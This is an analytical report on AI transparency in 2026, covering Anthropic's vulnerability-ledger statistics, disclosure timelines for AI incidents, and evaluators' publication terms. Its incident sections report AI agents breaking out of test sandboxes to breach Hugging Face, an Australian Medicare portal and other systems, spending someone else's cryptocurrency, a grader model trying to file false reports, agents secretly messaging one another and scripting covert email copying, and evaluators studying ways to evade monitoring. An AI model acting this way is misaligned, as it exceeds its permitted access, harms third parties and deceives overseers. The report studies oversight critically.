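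Outside scrutiny found errors early. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* pointed out in June that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicized at the launch. The flaw now appears on the dashboard. Garrity also found that only 14 of the 27 fixed findings in the ledger listed a CVE, although all 27 had one.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is Garrity's analysis of the November 2 data. By then Anthropic had 37,966 candidates, of which 7,349 (19.4%) appeared in the ledger. VulnCheck describes these as "made public", but many entries still give only a hash, a status and a severity rating. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down Garrity's count:

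| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainer | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| **Total** | **7,349** |

The first two rows add up to 5,083 findings that reached maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard gives 5,087, so the company and its critic agree almost exactly on how many flaws it has reported. They differ much more on repairs:

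| | May–June | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger, according to VulnCheck | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported the mismatch in September and wondered whether Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger without enough review. Timing may explain part of the gap. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes full details, so the ledger might not list a repaired flaw as fixed right away. But the November update came 55 days after Garrity's analysis, long enough for the wait to end on all 421 patches, and the ledger still listed only 217 fixes. Late updates, extensions or entries that Anthropic relabeled as duplicates could account for the rest, but outsiders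 can't tell which.

VulnCheck reports that fixes rose by 15 between September and November, while Anthropic's dashboard shows an increase of 208 over the same period. The dashboard's figure is the more plausible measure of recent repairs because the ledger lags, but outsiders can't use the ledger to identify most of the flaws included in that figure.

VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published so far in 2026. Anthropic's dashboard lists 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, which are similar public notices. VulnCheck's CVE count is higher because it includes credits to Anthropic found in other places, such as changes to the Linux kernel. None of these numbers is a count of flaws, because a flaw can have more than one CVE, as one FreeBSD flaw on the dashboard does, and some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice.

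#### What counts as a duplicate

*About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. If a finding repeats an issue that was already known, Anthropic marks it as withdrawn. These definitions don't fit VulnCheck's explanation for the rise in duplicates from 2 in September to over 1,650 in November. VulnCheck takes the rise as evidence that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports were queued.

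Anthropic had been sending maintainers repeat reports of its own findings. In October, according to Poireault, the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them. The November dashboard listed 3,225, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so about a third of the direct reports may have been repeats or mistakes. Anthropic explains the drop on its information page, which is good reporting practice, but volunteers had probably already spent time on some of the removed reports.

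In September, Garrity identified 18 published findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, which gives some support to his worry about delay.

### What maintainers thought of the reports

VulnCheck questions how the true positive rate could reach 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals were increasing. The definition of the rate mostly explains this. Outside firms decide whether a bug is real, and the rate includes real bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer will probably never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic acknowledges that a true positive doesn't necessarily make any software safer, and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

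The rate also covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, which is 63% of everything it has reported to them, and it publishes no true positive rate for these.

The experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, gives some idea of what that rate might be. In an earlier review of five findings from Mythos, he judged three to be false positives, one an ordinary bug and one a real vulnerability. By November 6 he had received 45 more reports and published 34. Of those 34, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. The share of real vulnerabilities among the 34 will therefore be between 18% and 44%, depending on the last nine.

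VulnCheck ties these reports to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched on October 8. Maintainers who ask for a scan check the results themselves. The curl figures therefore don't refute the 94.2% rate, which applies to findings that outside firms had checked. Stenberg also used a stricter test, because a real bug may not be a security problem. Curl is only one project, so its rate may not be typical. But a maintainer who signs up for OSS Scanner should expect results closer to Stenberg's than to Anthropic's headline rate.

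Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than the model does. In September, Garrity compared ledger findings that had ratings from both. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. This comparison leaves out findings that no maintainer has rated, and maintainers may have their own reasons to play down flaws in their software. Still, the result is consistent with the May review, in which the firms confirmed only 62.4% of the model's high and critical ratings. Garrity would like Anthropic to publish the factors behind each rating, so that readers could see where the model goes wrong.

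### Schneier's criticism and Anthropic's reasons

Security expert Bruce Schneier was skeptical of the May results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" because the model had found so many flaws and almost none had patches. He objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

Schneier also wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but he gave no evidence for this in the post. One of his readers replied that nobody could make that claim without the data Schneier had complained about not having. Schneier's point about secrecy is stronger, since it holds whether or not Mythos is the best model.

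In its May update, Anthropic explained why it was withholding details. Publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers, so the company follows the usual 90-day disclosure practice and promises more detail once patches are widespread. It also wants a person to confirm most findings before they reach a maintainer. Maintainers were already getting a flood of poor AI-generated reports, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

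In May, Anthropic counted 530 reports of serious flaws and 75 patches for them. It gave three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still early in the 90-day window, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

The first explanation was reasonable in May but no longer holds, because all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22 were past the 90-day mark by August 20. Even if all 629 patches on the November dashboard were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still lack a known patch, though removing duplicates would lower that share. Some flaws may have been fixed without an announcement, but the shortage of people looks like the main problem.

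The same shortage affects the review stage. On October 8, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. By November 2, it had almost 38,000 candidates and had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic could reasonably keep the details of all these findings secret for a while, but it would have less reason to withhold totals, such as how many serious flaws are still open past their deadline. Poireault reports that Anthropic had not responded by publication to a request for comment on VulnCheck's November analysis.

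### The survey of partners

Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reports are in its partners' own software. CNA reported on October 6 that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scans had found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

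The figure of 5,500 confirmed flaws fits the public record. If reviewers had checked about 6,000 findings by early October and judged somewhat over 90% of them to be real, they would have confirmed about that many. Outsiders have no similar record to compare with the partners' own count of 129,000 flaws, and some companies may have stricter standards than others for calling a flaw "verified".

Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, adds that the data came from only 33 organizations, an average of almost 4,000 flaws each. Early partner results suggest that such a number is possible. By May, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. But a few very large software companies could still account for most of the 129,000 flaws.

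#### Is the true figure five times higher?

Anthropic called its total an undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Both news reports link this to the limited number of partners in the survey, and neither describes a calculation behind the estimate.

The "at least five" multiplier could come from simple scaling. Glasswing had about 50 initial partners and announced about 150 more in June. The 33 that supplied data were about one in six of these 200. If the others found as many flaws on average, the full total would be about six times the total from those 33, and "at least five" would be a cautious estimate.

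But the newer partners had at most two of the survey's four months to find flaws. If all 33 respondents were initial partners and every organization found flaws at the same rate, each of the 150 newcomers would have found half as many as each respondent, and the multiplier would fall to about 3.8. It could be lower still if the most active users were the ones that answered, which seems likely because companies with impressive results have more to report. But the survey ended in July, so adding later discoveries would raise the total.

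A multiplier of five is therefore possible but unproven. Readers could test it if Anthropic published each respondent's count and the month the respondent joined, without names, and explained how it chose whom to survey. Anthropic may have to group some of the largest counts so that nobody can guess which companies they belong to.

#### Why 217 fixes and 9,300 patches can both be right

Punto Informatico also reports over 9,300 patches, but this figure and VulnCheck's 217 mostly describe different software. The 217 are open-source findings that Anthropic has marked as fixed in its ledger. The 9,300 include patches that partners made to their own products, which don't need to appear in the ledger. Even if the 9,300 included all 629 patches on the dashboard, more than 8,600 would have come from elsewhere.

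Partners can also fix flaws faster, because a company can assign an employee to fix its own code, while an open-source project may have to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic gave this explanation in May, when customers of Claude Security had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Todd reports that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many issues they had patched. The total number of flaws includes those found by the other partners, whose patches are missing from the 9,300 reported, so dividing 9,300 by that total to get a repair rate of about 7% would be a mistake. A useful rate would include only the partners that gave both numbers.

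### Who can verify what

Outsiders can check some findings thoroughly, such as CVE-2026-5194, a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt connections. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built an attack that could forge the certificate of a bank's website. Outsiders can test this flaw, like other repaired flaws, without access to the model, and the wolfSSL maintainers can confirm who reported it and when.

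These checks wouldn't show how the model found the flaw. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found nearly all of its early examples without human steering. To check that, someone would need records of the prompts, the failed attempts and any help from staff. The same limit applies to most of the program's broader claims:

| Claim | Who can check it now | What others would need |
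|---|---|---|
| A named open-source flaw was real and has a patch | Anyone with the technical skill | Nothing more |
| 629 reported flaws have patches | Anthropic; each maintainer for its own project | The full list of patched flaws |
| 94.2% of reviewed findings were real | Anthropic and the review firms | A random sample, including rejected findings |
| Partners found 129,000 verified flaws | Each partner for its own share | Counts by partner and a common definition |
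| The true impact is at least five times higher | Nobody, without more data | The calculation and results from more partners |

Partners' software releases offer indirect evidence. Anthropic notes that one release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. Outsiders can count those patches, but only the company knows how many came from Mythos. Anthropic also says a partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but it doesn't name the bank, so outsiders can't currently check the claim.

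It is mostly unknown what happens after a patch is released. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of the 442 CVEs, and takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had easier targets. Deciding between these explanations would require data on how quickly users installed the fixes, and on attacks against similar flaws that Anthropic didn't find.

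Anthropic's announcements of April, May and June give no figures for misuse by partners, suspended accounts or rejected applications, and the dashboard tracks only flaws. This doesn't mean that misuse occurred, and vetted companies working on their own code may give Anthropic little to report. But Anthropic is in a good position to detect misuse. Todd reports that members of the merged program must let it retain their data for misuse monitoring, though it plans an option without retention. Glasswing alone has about 200 organizations, so Anthropic could publish how many accounts it investigated and what it concluded without naming any organization.

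## How and when do incidents become public?

Most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 arose in developers' own tests, training runs and internal research, or in tests that outsiders ran, often with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Because these incidents did not involve vetted customers, they are poor evidence of how those customers behave. But their dates show how long developers took to notice that a powerful model had acted outside its permitted limits, and how long they then took to tell anyone.

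The table gives the main dates, all in 2026. A dash means that the accounts discussed below don't give a date.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned | First to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring | — | — | Early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | July 23 or later | — | July 30 | Anthropic |
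| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 (Australian time) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | June 26 | September | — | Mid-October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) | Hugging Face |
| Models take unauthorized actions in UK government tests | July 25–28 | — | — | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |
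| OpenAI's automated grader tries to submit false reports | October 6 | — | — | By October 16 | OpenAI |
| A research firm's agents probe Epoch AI's website | October 20 | — | — | By November 16 | Epoch AI and the firm |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly, but doesn't run them | A few weeks before disclosure | — | — | November 18 | OpenAI |

Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have had similar incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says both companies reported theirs months later, but gives no dates.

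In the Epoch AI case, a company called Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems in a mathematics benchmark maintained by Epoch, a research organization. The agents began looking for ways into Epoch's live website. Trajectory Labs says they used Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, but Epoch could not confirm this independently, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language summary of the case. Because Google did not run the experiment, the dates don't show how quickly it detects or reports incidents.

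### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The models were running as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI gives the dates in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 26.

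Hugging Face made the breach public on July 16, before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 started an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI's staff found the link and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on July 21 and later added dated updates.

Counted this way, OpenAI needed nine days to discover the breach and one more to publish. But its staff had seen related behavior weeks earlier. On May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, an alert led responders to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal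 system. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found, and cyber tests resumed on July 7.

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its monitoring tool raised an alert in June, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The people who saw the alert also needed to recognize what it meant and have a reason to stop the test.

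The public depends mostly on OpenAI for information about this earlier history. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13.

### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model retrieved both public and nonpublic files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed patient records.

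According to the government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the access took place early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days later, on September 10, Australian time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days because it counts from June 18, the American date of the access.

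OpenAI took up to 54 of those 83 days to find the incident and at least 29 to report it. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review that the company began after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI attributed the delay in reporting to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox for security tips, a choice Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called unacceptable. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and found the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19. Meanwhile, one official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Albanese announced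 the breach on September 24. The two weeks between the email and the announcement therefore resulted at least as much from the government's choices as from OpenAI's.

The first public account also needed correcting. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that three other Australian sites might be involved, and that the deputy prime minister considered the activity there "entirely normal". One of the three belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Documents the government released on November 23 indicate that the agent had tried and failed to get nonpublic medical data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. The failed attempt did no damage, but it was a near miss that a count made in September would have left out.

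### Anthropic's evaluations and the UK institute's tests

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards in an outside company's test environment and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

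In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, summarizes the company's answers to his earlier questions. The first breach happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

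Anthropic's account partly supports that criticism. The company says it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward, and that its security work had overlooked third-party evaluations most of all. It later added that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. However, it published within a week of starting to look. By September it had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on another organization's system.

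The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was faster overall. It ran its tests from July 25 to 28 and reported on August 4, seven days after the last run. Its job was easier than the developers' because it was examining a few days of its own tests, while they had to search months of old logs. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives a total of 19 recorded actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

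### Slow to detect or slow to disclose?

For four cases, the known dates make it possible to separate the time before discovery from the time after it:

| Case | Incident to discovery | Discovery to notice | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days or less | 29 days or more | 43 days or more |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 84 days or more | — | 7 days or less |
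| Cryptocurrency payment | 67–96 days | — | 12–45 days |

The figures are ranges where exact dates are missing. For example, Anthropic's first breach happened on an unspecified day in April, at least 84 days before the review began (counting from April 30).

In all four cases, more time probably passed before the developer understood what had happened than between then and publication, though the difference was smallest in the Medicare case. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents would therefore have removed only part of the delay, and would not have shortened the months when no one at Anthropic had noticed the first breach.

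OpenAI's disclosure page shows the same problem on a larger scale. By October 16, the page covered 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had occurred in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one June case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The AI model grading its work did not consistently treat this as a problem. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks.

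The October 6 incident appeared on the page within ten days, which may mean that the new monitoring works. But any October incident that was public by October 16 must have had a short delay. An October incident that OpenAI takes three months to find won't appear until January. The average delay for recent incidents therefore looks shorter than it will turn out to be, and a fair comparison has to wait until the slow cases have had time to become public.

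#### OpenAI's targets for disclosure

OpenAI set itself deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16 with the first six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

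Cases that affect a third party go on the slow track, so the deadlines don't cover incidents like the Medicare breach, where an outside organization most needs to know. OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice in such cases as soon as possible. The details can reasonably wait, because the affected organization may still have an open vulnerability and the first account may be wrong. But neither reason justifies a long wait before telling that organization privately. A separate deadline for private notice would fix this.

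### Who discloses first

OpenAI has sometimes acknowledged incidents only after someone else reported them. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* gives the example of an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. It also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki takeover and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. Under its rules at the time, the case did not call for disclosure, so the company did not regard this as a late disclosure.

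Outsiders are much less likely to report an incident first when only the developer has the logs. If OpenAI had not published the cryptocurrency case, the wallet's owner might have noticed missing money but would have had little reason to suspect an AI model being tested. It is therefore hard to judge a developer's openness from the cases it discloses voluntarily, since no one else knows how many similar cases it has not disclosed.

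Disclosure also helped other companies find incidents. Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 prompted OpenAI to contact it, and Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's statement on July 21. OpenAI later searched its own logs and found the Medicare breach. According to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Without Hugging Face's announcement, some of these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

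### Incidents among vetted customers

A customer program can have three main kinds of incident. An approved user may misuse the model, an outsider may gain a user's access, or the model may exceed its instructions while an honest user is running it. Nearly all of the cases above are of the last kind, except that a developer or tester was running the model instead of a customer.

There are far fewer published figures on customers. The OpenAI and Anthropic announcements discussed earlier don't include the number of suspended accounts or confirmed cases of misuse, although OpenAI did publish misuse figures for DALL·E 2 in 2022.

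Access by outsiders is a separate risk, which the press reported on in spring 2026 in connection with Claude Mythos Preview. A company that restricts a model because it considers it dangerous should be able to say when outsiders gained access, when it noticed, what they did with the model and when it shut them out. With those dates, readers could separate detection from disclosure, as in the table above.

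Honest customers could also have incidents like those in the developers' tests. Anthropic says that some early access partners work with reduced safeguards for defensive security work, and that partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate their test environments, state in every prompt what is out of bounds, and monitor runs so that a person learns of any violation. As of August 31, it was still developing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

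Such an incident would start on the partner's systems, so the partner might be the only one to notice. The partner would have to recognize the problem and report it to Anthropic before Anthropic could include it in any figure it published. The partner may be reluctant to report it if the model has damaged a supplier's system, or if the partner could lose access as a result.

### Why the number of incidents is not a rate

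OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The reason is easiest to see as a formula:

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents disclosed

Suppose a developer has disclosed 19 incidents. If it detects 80% of incidents and discloses 60% of those, the true number is about 40. If it detects 20% and discloses 10% of those, the true number is 950. Readers usually know neither percentage. A developer that improves its monitoring will disclose more incidents, even if its models' behavior has improved.

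The available totals differ enormously. OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents in October. A lawsuit California filed on November 16 alleges at least 80 episodes in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, according to andreyex.ru's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*. No court has tested that claim yet. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because many of the episodes may turn out to be harmless and one incident can involve many episodes. At Epoch AI, for example, about 40 agents sent 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours, which analysts might count as one incident or as 40.

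The amount of use is also missing. OpenAI's review of old logs covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs. If the total were two billion, 19 incidents would be about one in every 105 million runs, while 20,000 episodes would be one in every 100,000, a rate about a thousand times higher. Neither rate is a real estimate, because the incidents and episodes may not all come from those runs and Mills's figure includes Anthropic. But the gap shows how much the rate depends on what counts as an incident.

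Comparisons between models and over time have the same weakness. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions in the UK institute's tests, but if the institute had run it 17 times for every two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models would have had the same rate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization that tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, up about 8% from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. If the use of AI agents grew by more than 8% between March and August, reported incidents per task fell. The period also includes the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when more people were looking for such incidents and more journalists were writing about them.

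Developers can choose to publish how much their models are used. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered chats with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the number of unfiltered chats in its title. Reviewing a random sample of these chats could show how often the models gave dangerous answers. If reviewers read 100,000 chats and found no dangerous answers, the true rate would probably be below three in 100,000, which could still mean almost 4,000 dangerous answers among the 133 million.

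## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish?

Outside evaluators can examine unreleased models and internal logs only if the developer gives them access. In return, the developer usually gets some control over what they publish. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to review and approve evaluators' publications. At least two of its November 2026 agreements leave the conclusions to the evaluators but still let OpenAI withhold much of the evidence.

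### The usual bargain

OpenAI checks outside evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators sign a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI may then give them early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI offers to pay all evaluators, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

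OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. Under one, an evaluator may use its work in research publications only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product and the contract's terms, so an evaluator could need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. Under another, less restrictive excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't cover noncommercial research on publicly available versions of the technology.

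That exemption is less useful than it sounds, because the most informative tests often use a version that OpenAI will never release. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). METR's report opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Lawyers have an obvious role in protecting secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff, who normally look after a company's image, should help approve a safety evaluation.

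The known edits from such reviews are small. METR (2025) disclosed one material change to its report on OpenAI's safety tests for the gpt-oss models, and the change did not affect its conclusions. METR had compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to show how the company responded to a recommendation. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. Readers therefore lost some evidence of whether outside advice had changed OpenAI's paper.

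For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which nonpublic facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, so publication doesn't depend on a company's release schedule.

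A finding can disappear at any step between the choice of evaluator and the final approval:

| Step | How a finding can disappear | Would readers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The developer passes over people who would have asked harder questions | Rarely |
| Scope | The contract leaves out a model, a period or a question | Yes, if the evaluator publishes the scope |
| Access | Records arrive late or incomplete | Only if the evaluator spots the gap and reports it |
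| Interviews | The evaluator may not repeat what an employee said | Only if the evaluator may disclose that restriction |
| Drafting | The evaluator softens the text to keep a good relationship | Only if the evaluator admits it |
| Redaction | The developer removes evidence | Yes, if the report marks the gap |
| Final approval | The developer delays or refuses permission | Probably not, if no report appears |

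### How METR and Redwood wrote the Hugging Face report

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach ran into several of these problems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, produced their report.

The outside evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the work stretched to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have had to write the report without those transcripts.

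Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three researchers also had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They could therefore read what the agents had done but couldn't rerun the situation with that model to test an explanation. There was too much material for three people to read, and Mother Jones quotes the researchers admitting that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

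OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. According to Reuters, OpenAI's feedback also led METR and Redwood to reorganize and clarify the report, shift its emphasis and adjust its tone. The two groups said that, apart from the redactions, they had cut nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They defended those conclusions and spoke well of the access they ended up with. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

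The worry about losing future invitations is reasonable, since a harsh report that ended them could leave the public knowing less about the next incident. But that worry probably made the text milder, because the researchers needed OpenAI's cooperation. Readers can't tell how much milder, since a change of emphasis isn't visible the way a blacked-out line is. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access comes at a cost, even if no one says so.

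A second study by METR and Redwood had stricter publication terms. From July 21 to August 11, each group sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The full report covered ways to evade monitoring, which justified some secrecy but not hiding the fact that OpenAI had removed something. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

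### Promises in September, negotiations in October

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators.

In private talks, however, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. By October 8, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand. Reuters did not report a similar change at OpenAI. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but the companies' replies support part of them.

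Anthropic said the description did not fit *all* of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. But Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company. A new evaluator may well make more mistakes, which is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on a draft. A right to approve reports would also let Anthropic block them, and it applies to the evaluators with the most to gain from pleasing the company.

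OpenAI said it would redact confidential information from reports but was not seeking approval over their full text. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms are better than those in its 2025 contract excerpts and those of the monitoring study.

Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask for such terms. In AI evaluation, though, a fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. If a model learned to deceive because of how its developer trained it, an evaluator could not fully explain the problem without describing the training.

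The companies mainly feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. One person told Reuters that the proposed precautions included having employees watch evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That bar could cause problems because few organizations do this work.

#### Faculty and the evaluators' letter

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said the two companies were still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Reuters does not say whether Anthropic considers Faculty a new evaluator. If Anthropic does, it could approve or block Faculty's reports, which would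 contradict Amodei's promise.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation addresses the pressure that METR and Redwood described, because an evaluator that can't lose future access over a critical report has less reason to soften it. The letter doesn't bind any company, and the White House accord that AI executives signed in late September doesn't specify how independent reviews should work, so each evaluator had to negotiate its own terms.

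### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

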